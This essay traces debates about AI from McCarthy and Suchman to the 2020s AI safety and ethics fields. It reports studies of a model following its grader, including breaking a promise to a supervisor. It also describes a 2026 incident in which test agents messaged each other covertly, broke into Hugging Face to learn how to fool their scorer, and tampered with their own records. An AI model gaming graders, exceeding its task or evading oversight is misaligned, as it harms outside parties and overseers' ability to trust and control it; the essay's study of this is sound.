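AI researchers had their own complaints about the people who studied them. In a mainly negative review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that Brian Bloomfield edited in 1987, McCarthy objected to sociologists and philosophers who had not done their homework. He did not object to the sociology of AI as such, though he thought it surely less interesting than AI.

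As far as McCarthy could see, Bloomfield had written about the culture of AI without talking to anyone in it. Bloomfield had relied on books by Weizenbaum and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, and McCarthy called his information third-hand. S. G. Shanker's chapter had 124 notes, but none referred to technical work from the previous 30 years. McCarthy thought this had allowed Shanker to invent and then attack a doctrine that Claude Shannon's theory of information could measure a program's knowledge. J. Schopman had written about the Dartmouth project of 1956 without reading its proposal or interviewing the participants, most of whom were still alive. McCarthy contrasted Schopman with Herbert Stoyan, who was in East Germany and not free to travel when he began a history of the programming language LISP, but wrote to everyone involved.

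These are fair complaints, and McCarthy also gave credit where he thought it was deserved. He found James Fleck's history of British research more or less accurate, and he took the chapter by the sociologist Harry Collins most seriously. Collins had divided expert systems into four levels. The simplest put a rule book into a computer. The second added experts' rules of thumb but only advised people, the third acted on its own, and the fourth would have common sense.

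Collins illustrated the difficulty of common sense with a cricket match. One side accidentally fielded an extra man during an over, a set of six balls, and nobody noticed until much later. No rule covered this, so the umpire had to consider what was fair, what the players and spectators would think fair, how to keep the game going and how to protect the authority of umpires. Collins doubted that a machine could do this. McCarthy agreed that nobody could write enough extra rules to cover such cases, but he hoped researchers would find a general way to express common sense in logic. He added that anyone who wants to show that something is impossible has to "prove theorems", as Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had done.

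A chatbot can now discuss the extra fielder sensibly, so Collins's doubt has not held up well, although the chatbot does not work by the logic McCarthy had hoped for. Players still might not accept a machine's ruling, since part of the umpire's task was to preserve their respect for umpires.

McCarthy's demand for theorems is reasonable for claims about what no machine can ever do, but it does not apply to most claims about harm. Hager did not need a theorem to show AECL that the Therac-25 was dangerous. McCarthy also mentioned that lawyers and computer scientists at a conference in Boston had spoken respectfully of the program for the British Nationality Act. They may well have been right to admire it as a piece of logic. Friedman and Nissenbaum objected that the program correctly applied an unfair rule. Experts in logic had no particular reason to notice that the rule was unfair.

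### Do the charges apply to fieldworkers?

Suchman and Forsythe did the work that McCarthy accused Bloomfield and Schopman of neglecting. Suchman worked among AI researchers, filmed the users herself and printed transcripts that let readers check her conclusions. She also cited the technical literature on planning and explained how the help program chose each instruction, so the charge of ignorance does not apply to her. Forsythe's evidence was also first-hand, and the complaint that she took too little account of work on knowledge representation is much milder than McCarthy's criticism of Shanker.

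It is less clear whether Suchman showed that anything is impossible for machines. Suchman, who had Hubert Dreyfus on her thesis committee, called the copier's insensitivity to circumstances "a fundamental limitation". Her films prove that the copier had this limitation. If she meant that every machine that works from a plan has it, McCarthy could fairly have asked for an argument based on more than one copier. Her recent claim that no one can reduce human conversation to digital input is also general and needs the same kind of argument.

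Philip Agre tried to criticise AI while still building it. In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997) he looked back on his years as a graduate student in MIT's AI laboratory. At first he could hardly read philosophy or sociology, because he treated every text as a vague description of a program. Later he noticed that AI researchers used ordinary words such as "planning" with an exact meaning inside a program and a broad one outside it, and could slide from one to the other without realising it. A program that put symbols in order could then seem to explain how people make dinner.

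Agre found that his colleagues had little use for criticism unless it came with something to build. With David Chapman he wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi did not plan its moves in advance but chose each one according to what was around the penguin at the time. This gave Suchman's view of action a form that engineers could test. Herbert Simon and Alonso Vera replied in 1993 that such programs still worked with symbols, and Suchman answered them in the same journal. Agre wanted researchers to practice both design and criticism. His approach addresses McCarthy's complaints better than any other in this dispute, but a colleague could use Pengi's technique and ignore the argument behind it.

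Few technical researchers have taken up the social scientists' methods. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research with human subjects was valuable, but the technical researchers tended to value it less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. Many respondents said they lacked time, money or access to participants. The survey drew mainly on people who had attended one conference, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. As an example of what such research can catch, Bo and colleagues describe how engineers developed ways for AI systems to explain their answers, assuming that explanations would help people make better decisions. Studies with users found that explanations could make people rely on a system too much and decide worse.

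### "AI" as a name for many things

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that the name was a marketing term from the beginning. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender argues that calling all of these AI makes separate systems, built for separate purposes, look like one thing that can learn anything. She objects most to researchers who offer a very large dataset or a collection of varied tests as proof that they are near a general learning method.

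People inside the field made a similar criticism. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed the "flamboyant quality" of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" for encouraging unrealistic expectations. They responded with case studies and advice on choosing suitable applications.

Bender's description is out of date in one important respect, because a single chatbot now translates, writes programs and proves theorems. These are no longer separate systems, and some of the generality she doubts is real. But she is right about many other products called AI. She mentions systems that are supposed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. A police force that buys one because chatbots are impressive has no evidence that it works, and the people it wrongly identifies will have had no say in the purchase.

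## Whether danger comes from machines, their users or their owners

When a police force arrests the wrong person because a program matched a face wrongly, people can blame the program, the officer who believed it or the force that bought it. The writers in this history similarly disagreed about whether danger comes from machines, their users or their owners, and most of them argued from stories, analogies or a single program. Researchers in the 2020s can test trained systems, run experiments on the people who use them and follow millions of workers through payroll records.

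### What each answer predicts

Norbert Wiener thought the danger came from the machine. A learning machine can come to pursue something its makers did not intend, so it can do harm even if they meant well and its users made no mistake. If he was right, different companies that train machines in similar ways should run into the same problem. The problem should also get worse as machines get better at earning whatever their training rewards, and warning users should do little to prevent it.

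Joseph Weizenbaum was more worried about users. In his view, a machine with no aims can do harm if people credit it with understanding, care or reliability that it lacks. Because the harm depends on how the machine appears and what people believe about it, even a weak program like ELIZA can cause it.

Critics of automation, and later sociologists who studied organisations, focused on the people who owned the machine and decided how to use it. They would expect the same system to have different effects in different firms or countries, and a new law or a change in incentives to alter those effects even if the machine stayed the same.

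A fair test would change the machine, the users or the owner and keep the other two the same. Real events seldom allow this, but some experiments come close.

### A model that follows its grader

Developers now train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use the score as a proxy for the honest, useful work they want. A model could learn to do that work or to do whatever the grader scores highly, and nobody can tell which by watching it as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

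Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference by changing what a model took to be true about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared them:

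gap = how often a copy uses the style if the grader prefers it − how often a copy uses it if the grader prefers the opposite

The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows users, who in these documents always want the opposite. The researchers needed this conflict because, when they had tried documents about one party at a time, models inferred that a style one authority liked was probably liked by the others too. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the instructions, since a capable model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.

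They tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one training run. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions' choices generally favoured the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

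Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing its task. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they said that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The late version had already broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents had not taught it to do so. Documents saying that the grader valued honesty mostly stopped it, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

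This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The run included no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product that customers used. In two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and less certain. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, they could not tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or the method had failed.

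The result still bears on the exchange between Wiener and Arthur Samuel in 1960. Samuel could say that the model's aim came from people, since they wrote the grader. But it was not the aim they wanted, and the late version followed it against the stated wishes of the company's leadership. John McCarthy imagined something similar in 1972, a machine that controls its designer to get a reward button pressed. The study supports Wiener's argument about mistaken purposes, but it provides no evidence that the model wanted power, or anything beyond a good score on tasks like these.

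The effect also depended on what people chose to reward. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, had trained two openly available models by rewarding them for cheating on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. A company may therefore reduce the problem by repairing its graders, so the problem depends partly on how owners behave.

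### People who confide in chatbots

Weizenbaum had only anecdotes about how people treated ELIZA. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject they liked. Heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

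This does not clearly support Weizenbaum, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. People randomly assigned to have personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could choose any subject, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Confiding in a machine may therefore not be what makes people depend on it. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell how they would have fared without one.

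Weizenbaum also claimed that people's trust was unwarranted. To test this, researchers have to compare what users believe with how well the system performs. The user studies of AI explanations that Bo and colleagues describe come closer to doing so.

Better machines deserve more trust than ELIZA did, but they are not always safer. A chatbot that is wrong twice in 100 answers may do more harm than one that is wrong 20 times, if users check every answer from the less accurate one but have stopped checking the other because it is usually right.

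The company that owns and sells a chatbot can also cause misplaced trust. If the company presented the chatbot as safe for children when it was not, parents would trust the chatbot too much partly because the company had encouraged them to.

### Employers and young workers

A machine that works perfectly and deceives nobody can still put people out of work, so employment is a good place to look for the influence of owners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

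Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already disputed an earlier version of this finding, which put the decline at 16 per cent. They agreed that young workers in these occupations were struggling, but thought that blaming AI was a flawed diagnosis. The update does not settle the dispute, because it shows that the gap has grown but not why.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. These findings are compatible. For example, if a firm used to hire 100 people a year while 80 left, and now hires 90 while 70 leave, it still grows by 20 a year, but ten fewer applicants get a job.

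Canadian evidence gives less reason to blame AI. A Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In January 2026, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* found that employment had generally grown since November 2022, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 49, but AI's effect was hard to separate from other changes in the labour market.

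Remote work is a rival explanation for the loss of junior jobs, since many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that once they separated the two influences, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared. One possible reason is that firms find beginners harder to train remotely. If Lambert and Schindler are right, the way employers organised work harmed young people more than AI did.

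Employers may also have reasons to exaggerate what AI does. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It adds that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. Genre and Parpais, who analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms, thought the main challenge for firms was now using AI well enough to improve their organisation and performance, rather than adopting it.

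The results differ between countries, as critics of automation would expect, but so do the data and methods, so these differences are weak evidence about employers. In both the French study and some Canadian evidence, the difficulty lies in hiring. The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019 mainly because people without work found it harder to get a job, not because more workers lost one. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the increase. Wiener had offered his help to a union, but unions mostly bargain for people who already have jobs, which leaves applicants whom firms never hire with nobody to bargain for them.

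### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July.

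The test asked agents to exploit flaws in software, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without doing the task. However, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained this way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built the check the agents were trying to evade, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

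Wiener's account fits this closely. The developers wanted to measure skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. METR found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and joined in anyway. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This counts against blaming a single careless firm, though the companies compete and train their models in similar ways.

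The incident gives less support to the idea that machines turn against people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to tamper with their own records. At least one agent, quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged the activity malicious and took no part in it.

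Weizenbaum's account fits least well, because the attack didn't depend on anyone at OpenAI confiding in the agents or mistaking them for people. Staff did trust the barriers around the agents too much, but that is a more ordinary mistake. The records were so large that the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, but warned that such help was often unreliable. Weizenbaum might have worried more that readers of the report would see excitement and comradeship in the words "We've found other agents!", which appeared in one agent's reasoning when it came across the messages. Those words alone are no better evidence of feeling than ELIZA's replies were.

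A sociologist of organisations would start several weeks earlier. OpenAI says in its technical report that it left off certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. In May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages, but the leaders responsible for dealing with such incidents did not grasp how important the messages were. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the software store to exchange messages, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

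These facts fit Charles Perrow's account of accidents in complex systems. But several people had noticed part of the problem in time, so the organisation also failed to pass on and act on what it knew. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In its report, the company describes the agents' actions as unintended and says it is strengthening its containment and monitoring. METR could not check the company's account of its safeguards, because the two had agreed to exclude safeguards from the investigation.

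Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a very large allowance of time and computing. This finding supports both Wiener and the sociologists, because the tendency to cheat belonged to the machines but OpenAI set the allowance.

### Rivals or parts of one account

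Blaming the machines and blaming the owner are compatible explanations of the break-in, because the harm required both agents that tried to cheat and a test too poorly guarded to contain them. Suppose agents try to break out in one test out of ten, and the barriers fail in one attempt out of ten. Harm then occurs in one test out of a hundred, and halving either figure halves the harm. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the harm came from each cause, but it does make sense to ask which would be easier to reduce.

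A company might also reward a chatbot for answers that people like, and the chatbot might learn to please users instead of helping them. Users would then trust it more than they should. The harm to them would result from both the owner's choice of reward and the wrong aim the machine learned from it. Højmark and colleagues tested programming rather than flattery, so their study makes this sequence plausible but does not establish it.

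The answers do lead to different predictions about what will happen as machines improve. If more capable machines try to get round their instructions more often, and are also better at defeating barriers, owners will have to take more care each year just to stay as safe as before. But if misbehaviour depends mainly on impossible tasks, bad graders and poor supervision, careful owners can keep it rare however capable the machines become.

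To decide between these, researchers would have to repeat the test of loyalty to the grader on many training runs from several companies, including finished products and tasks that last for days. If the tendency survived safety training and better graders, and was stronger in more capable models, Wiener's case would be very strong. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. METR could not do this in its own investigation at OpenAI because the origin of the behaviour was outside the agreed scope and it had no access to the main model involved.

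Testing Weizenbaum's claim would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot heavily, lightly or not at all, and follows them for at least a year. Some would also get accurate figures on how often the chatbot is wrong. If their trust in it then fell to a sensible level, better information would solve most of the problem. If they still trusted it too much, they would be behaving as Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users did.

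The most useful evidence about the owners' role would come from similar firms that adopt the same system, some committed to training beginners and others free to stop hiring them. Researchers would have to follow applicants as well as staff, because payroll records leave out people whom no firm hires. If young people did equally badly at both kinds of firm, the machine's abilities would matter more than the employer's choices.

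## Whether the early debates led to today's AI safety field

In 1960, Norbert Wiener described the problem of a machine that pursues the purpose people gave it instead of the one they meant. Højmark and colleagues studied the same problem in 2026 when they tested whether a model followed its grader. Writers disagree about whether AI safety researchers inherited the problem from Wiener. Some trace the field in a continuous line back to cybernetics, while others think it began separately around 2000, among people who had little contact with the early debates or with academic AI.

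### Arguments that recur

Wang (2024) takes the first view in *Contesting AI Safety*, arguing that concern about AI as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) has its own intellectual history, which began with cybernetics. Wang quotes Wiener's article on the approaching "dominance of the machine", and uses this history to explain why "safety" meant different things in two American documents. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about AI models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights focused more on harms such as discrimination, which can occur when a system is working normally.

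The old and new arguments are alike. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might use up everything people need to live, without any hostility towards them. Wiener's bottle factory has the same flaw in its goal, but it only bankrupts its owner, who can still switch it off. Bostrom's machine is clever enough to stop people from interfering, so his example roughly combines Wiener's factory with I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine.

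Later authors also cite the earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Chalmers both built on Good's argument about the intelligence explosion, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted Wiener's warning about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019). But people who reach an idea by themselves often look for predecessors afterwards. Russell's quotation is therefore weak evidence that Wiener helped to start the field, which was already well established by 2019.

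A contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the field's early discussion took place, posted extracts from Wiener's article and remarked on how strongly they overlapped with the forum's own writing about AI risk. One essay he compared with it was Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother away from a burning building, and the device blows the building up. Wiener had used "The Monkey's Paw" to make the same point. Stories about wishes that go wrong are old, so Yudkowsky could easily have arrived at the argument without reading Wiener. The contributor's surprise suggests that the article was not standard reading on the forum, though one person's surprise is weak evidence of what the founders had read.

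### McCarthy's testimony

The best-known evidence for a break is John McCarthy's review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that he had invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics focused too much on analog feedback, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Marvin Minsky told McCarthy that he knew both Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann but was not influenced by either, because he disagreed with their ideas.

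Minsky did acknowledge a debt to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, two pioneers of cybernetics, so the founders of AI rejected Wiener more thoroughly than his field.

McCarthy also recalled a panel on the history of AI, which he thought had taken place in 1979. He asked who had read Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" early in their work on AI, and nobody said they had. Turing had explained in that paper that AI was a matter of programming computers, not building special machines. Researchers later did what he had recommended, apparently without reading him. McCarthy believed the paper became well known only after an anthology reprinted it in 1956.

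These memories come from one man, who wrote them down decades later and had reasons to emphasise his independence from Wiener. They also concern the founders of AI, most of whom did not found AI safety. Even if McCarthy ignored Wiener's warnings, Bostrom could still have learned from them. But the testimony makes it unlikely that AI laboratories taught Wiener's concerns to each new generation of students. The 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni might have started such a tradition, but Donald Michie never managed to hold a second meeting.

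### From Vinge to Bostrom

People outside the laboratories kept discussing Good's argument. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted it in "The Coming Technological Singularity", which he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993. Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had worked in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, had predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years. He regarded these robots as humanity's descendants and was fairly cheerful about the prospect of them replacing humans.

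Vinge and Moravec found enthusiastic readers among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in an email list run by the Extropians, a Californian transhumanist group. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but he soon decided that it would be dangerous unless its designers gave it the right goals. He called AI with such goals "friendly". Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

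Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* starts the history of modern alignment research with Yudkowsky, then Bostrom, then the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics long considered the subject "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, so its researchers built their own institutions, with their own training programmes, donors and forums. Some told Krueger that they did not publish at the usual conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Such a community could easily rediscover an argument from 1960 without knowing it was old.

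Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these movements and now criticises them, goes further. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that AI safety and the leading AI companies both came directly out of transhumanism and related movements, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence today. The careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the claim about AI safety. The claim about artificial general intelligence is doubtful, because some of the researchers Michie polled in 1972 already took a machine takeover seriously, long before the Extropians existed. Those researchers did not organise around the idea, however, while the transhumanist movement produced people who wanted to work on the problem full-time and eventually found donors to pay them.

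The idea of an intelligence explosion therefore has a fairly clear lineage, from Good through Vinge to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It is much harder to find a similar chain of readers for Wiener's argument about purposes.

### The Asilomar panel of 2009

AI researchers took up the subject again in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of their main society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He commissioned a panel on AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. Nineteen people attended the panel's meeting at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

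Margaret Boden, a member of the panel, had written about AI's social implications in the 1970s, so she was a personal link to the earlier debates. Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not members, but the panel's brief named Good and Vinge as sources of the idea that powerful machine intelligence might be unstoppable. The brief also included responding to fears of losing control.

One of the panel's three groups considered those fears. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely each version was. The group recommended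 telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The interim report did not give those reasons, so worried readers could not check them.

The other groups discussed nearer-term problems. They considered the risk of criminals using AI to study their victims, liability for a machine's unexpected decisions, and machines that appear to care about people. Joseph Weizenbaum had objected to such machines in 1983. The panel thought the field should involve ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, much as the director of Villa Serbelloni had in 1972.

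In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave about five years later, Selman said the panel had lacked urgency because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, he said, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Neural-network ideas from the 1980s had succeeded once researchers had vastly more computing power and data, which he took as support for Moravec's view that hardware was the main obstacle. On this account, the researchers were responding to results in their own field, not to earlier warnings. But Selman also recommended "Friendly AI by design", crediting Russell, so Yudkowsky's term had reached AI researchers.

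Unlike the 1972 meeting, the Asilomar panel had a successor, a Stanford programme that would report on AI's effects every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the programme's topics and noted that people had worried about it for over a hundred years. He thought such anxieties needed attention even if unwarranted, partly because they might slow or stop valuable research. The programme gave AI researchers a permanent place to discuss the danger, independent of the institutes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had founded.

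### A study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. These groups shared an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should greatly influence what people do now). The study examined the community's forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research and its prize competitions, according to the abstract reproduced in Princeton CITP's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

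Ahmed described in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, how the work began. In 2022, at Princeton, she and her colleagues started by looking at grants made by the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. They looked at who worked on AI safety and how those people had joined the field. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some philosophy. People in the field read blogs and a common set of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

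The oldest of these three books dates from 2014. Someone who joined the field by reading them would read about Good in Bostrom's book, but would have little reason to look up Weizenbaum or Lucy Suchman. This is the best evidence for a break between the early debates and today's field, because it concerns what newcomers read rather than what ideas they ended up with.

The study probably found many effective altruists partly because it started with a fund run by them. Researchers who started with university laboratories that make image-recognition programs harder to fool might have described a different field. Ahmed and colleagues also state that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events, which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes as an example of an unduly narrow definition. If the definition covers only catastrophes, it is less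 surprising that the field grew from circles concerned with them.

The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, also spoke to Hendrix. Burrell said that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers elsewhere had found many of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people. He did not name those papers, so they may not have included Ahmed's. The editors thought the earlier reviewers were discouraging criticism of the powerful, and the editors may have been right. But contributors with similar concerns are also less likely to challenge a shared assumption when they review one another's work.

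Ahmed and colleagues also argued that the community's spread through companies, universities and policy organisations guaranteed it a continuing voice in debates about AI. Frazier was more doubtful about its influence in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment, and the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) announced a talk on her preliminary findings. Such interviews could settle part of the question about the field's origins if interviewers asked people what they had read and when.

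### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics has closer ties to the early debates. Wang connects its approach with the work of Suchman and Virginia Eubanks. Suchman asks whose knowledge a system represents when its designers speak of a generic knower. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Eubanks studied programs that help decide who gets welfare or housing, and described the result as a "digital poorhouse". Rob Kling had examined a welfare agency's computer system forty years earlier.

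That resemblance is no better evidence of influence than the one between bottles and paperclips. In AI ethics, however, people and institutions also connect the two periods. Suchman was still publishing when the new field formed, as was Helen Nissenbaum, who classified the sources of bias in computer systems in 1996. The Association for Computing Machinery, which adopted Donn Parker's code of ethics in 1973, now runs one of the field's main conferences. Ahmed told Hendrix that her favourite anthropologist was Diana Forsythe, who had asked what builders of expert systems were doing when they said they were doing AI. Ahmed asked the same question about AI safety, so her study of that rival field descends directly from the social study of computing.

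AI ethics also draws on statistics, which computer scientists often need more than philosophy or anthropology when they measure whether a program makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. But the older work helps explain why AI ethics and AI safety tend to look for different causes of a problem. If a hiring program rejects good candidates, a safety researcher may suspect that it is pursuing the wrong objective, and an ethicist may ask whose past decisions it learned from and who chose to use it.

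Members of the AI safety and AI ethics fields have also criticised each other's priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, distinguish two main complaints. Critics of AI safety say that speculative disasters take money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, while critics of AI ethics say that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system. Both complaints can be fair about particular projects, but the two fields do not always have to compete, because better ways of inspecting a model could help to find both hidden goals and hidden prejudice.

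### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller also measured the division. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They gave each paper a score:

score = safety terms found ÷ (safety terms found + ethics terms found)

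A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term, for example, scores 0.75. A paper with only safety terms scores 1, and one with only ethics terms scores 0. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed.

They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. For comparison, they kept the links and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors at random. In the real network, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field were connected by five links or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled networks. The two fields are therefore further apart than they would be by chance, though not enormously.

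The figure of 83.1 per cent seems to show that people mostly work with others who lean the same way, not that the fields consist of specialists who never touch the other subject. Some 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. A paper's score counts for everyone who wrote it, so someone with only safety papers can never have written with someone who has only ethics papers. Any collaboration between the fields must therefore involve somebody with a mixed record.

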